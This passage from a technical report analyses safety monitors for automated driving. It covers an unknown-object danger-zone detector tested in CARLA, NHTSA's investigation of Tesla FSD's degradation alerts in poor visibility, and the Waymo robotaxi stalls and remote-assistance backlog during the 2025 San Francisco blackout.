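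The detector receives a camera image, a lidar scan, the speed and the steering angle. It is not given the zone and has to learn it from labelled examples. Taha and colleagues trained it on 33,802 samples from the CARLA simulator, then tested it on 6,351 samples that included 11 types of object absent from training, such as barrels, hay bales, cardboard boxes and shopping bags.

Only 1,043 of the 17,311 appearances of these unseen objects were in the danger zone. A monitor that flagged every appearance would raise about 17 alarms for each one in the danger zone, even if it made no mistakes. Filtering alarms by relevance can remove far more of them here than a better novelty score could.

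For harmful objects, the detector's mean average precision was 0.79 on familiar types and 0.65 on unseen ones. For harmless unseen objects it was only 0.35, mainly because every detection of a background structure counts as a mistake about an unseen object. Excluding those detections raised it to 0.73. The most common confusion was calling an object harmful one or two samples (0.3 to 0.6 seconds) too early, which errs on the safe side.

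The rule is cruder than the results suggest. As with the corridor that Yatbaz and colleagues used, danger depends only on position, so a shopping bag in the lane counts as much as a barrel. The zone's depth also grows in proportion to speed, whereas braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 50 km/h, the zone reaches 28 metres plus the minimum distance, about what a car needs with a one-second delay and braking at 7 m/s². At 100 km/h, it reaches 56 metres plus the minimum, but the car needs 83 metres under the same assumptions. Taha and colleagues present the rule as a proof of concept, and a better formula for the depth would be easy to substitute.

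### Tesla's software in glare, fog and dust

A US investigation gives a possible example of a monitor that missed a change of conditions. Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, steers and brakes using only cameras, and a human driver must supervise it. Its "degradation detection system" is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver, so it is a perception monitor as this report uses the term.

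NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened its investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) identifies nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

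These vehicles were known objects, so an unknown-object detector would have been the wrong tool. A monitor that flags only novelty might also have failed, because the regulator describes glare, fog and dust as relatively common, and Tesla's large fleet has presumably recorded many examples. A monitor that flags likely errors would suit this case better.

The case also shows that a correct alarm helps little if it comes late. A driver warned one second before impact at 100 km/h has 28 metres left and has probably not yet moved a foot to the brake. A handover needs an alarm while the cameras still work fairly well, which means more false alarms in conditions that never get worse.

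Tesla began to develop an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a deeper examination of a suspected defect, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The defect remains an allegation, and no recall had been reported by early December 2026.

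Most of what an engineer would want to know about Tesla's monitor isn't public. In a July 2026 letter to the company, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA asks for the detection logic, the thresholds, the counts of false alarms and misses, and a list of conditions that the system can't recognise. It also asks how Tesla reduced needless braking in poor visibility and whether this increased the misses. Without the counts, nobody outside Tesla can tell how the company balanced false alarms against misses.

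In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. Tesla may have done this because drivers tire of frequent loud warnings, but a quiet alert is also easier to miss. NHTSA also asks whether a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that FSD "can operate in all conditions" is accurate. If a system's design domain had no limit on visibility, an ODD monitor would have nothing to enforce in fog, and the system would have to rely entirely on the degradation monitor.

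### Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in that answers took longer than usual, and some waiting cars added to the congestion.

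In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The first hours went fairly smoothly, but at about 5 p.m. the requests rose well above their normal level, and at 5:55 p.m. the company suspended the service. Over the whole period, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and the car drove on by itself after over 96% of them. The count includes cars stuck in ordinary traffic, so some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals.

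The city's account is harsher. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. A stopped Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and others got in the way of fire crews twice. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The agency admits that it can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

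Waymo and SFMTA also disagree about how many cars first responders moved. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports Waymo's count of two, with the company's own crews or tow trucks retrieving another 62. SFMTA counts at least four moved by first responders and believes the true number is higher.

This doesn't look like a perception failure, because the cars mostly recognised the dark signals. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who called it an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The Voice of San Francisco reports that a Waymo manager at a city hearing blamed the scale of the blackout combined with the system's "cautious approach" to fully dark signals. Requesting human help at one dark signal is prudent and takes little staff time, but here hundreds of cars sent requests at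 once, which caused the trouble.

The arithmetic is similar to that for fog, except that the alarms depend on each other across cars as well as across frames. Suppose that 20 remote workers can each answer a request in 30 seconds, or 2,400 an hour together, for a fleet of 800 cars. If each car asks once every 30 minutes of driving, the workers can keep up. If a blackout makes each car ask once every 12 minutes, they can't, and the average wait grows to about 8 minutes. These numbers are invented, but any staff sized for unrelated requests will have the same problem when a single cause triggers them all. The waiting cars can then block one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that this gridlock is hard to clear if the operator treats each car as independent.

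Waymo responded by treating the blackout as one lasting condition instead of thousands of separate cases. The company can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for confirmation less often, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals alerts its staff. These changes should help with the next power cut, but less with a cause that nobody has thought to mark on the map, such as an earthquake that damages both roads and phone networks.

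Later events suggest that the wider problem remained. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that the mayor asked for statewide standards for emergencies and major events after Waymo cars were caught in gridlock on the Fourth of July. *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (KTVU, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state ordered the company off California's freeways after what Waymo called "recent freeway construction zone encounters". The freeway order is separate from the blackout, but it is also a response to an alarm, in which a regulator restricts where a whole fleet can drive.

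Waymo has not said what triggers a car's request for confirmation. It could be a novelty score, low confidence in the state of the signal, or a fixed rule about dark traffic lights. The filings also omit how many remote workers were on duty and how often they simply approved the car's planned action. If they nearly always did, most of the requests were false alarms. The city can't check, because Waymo treats the location and length of each stop as confidential.
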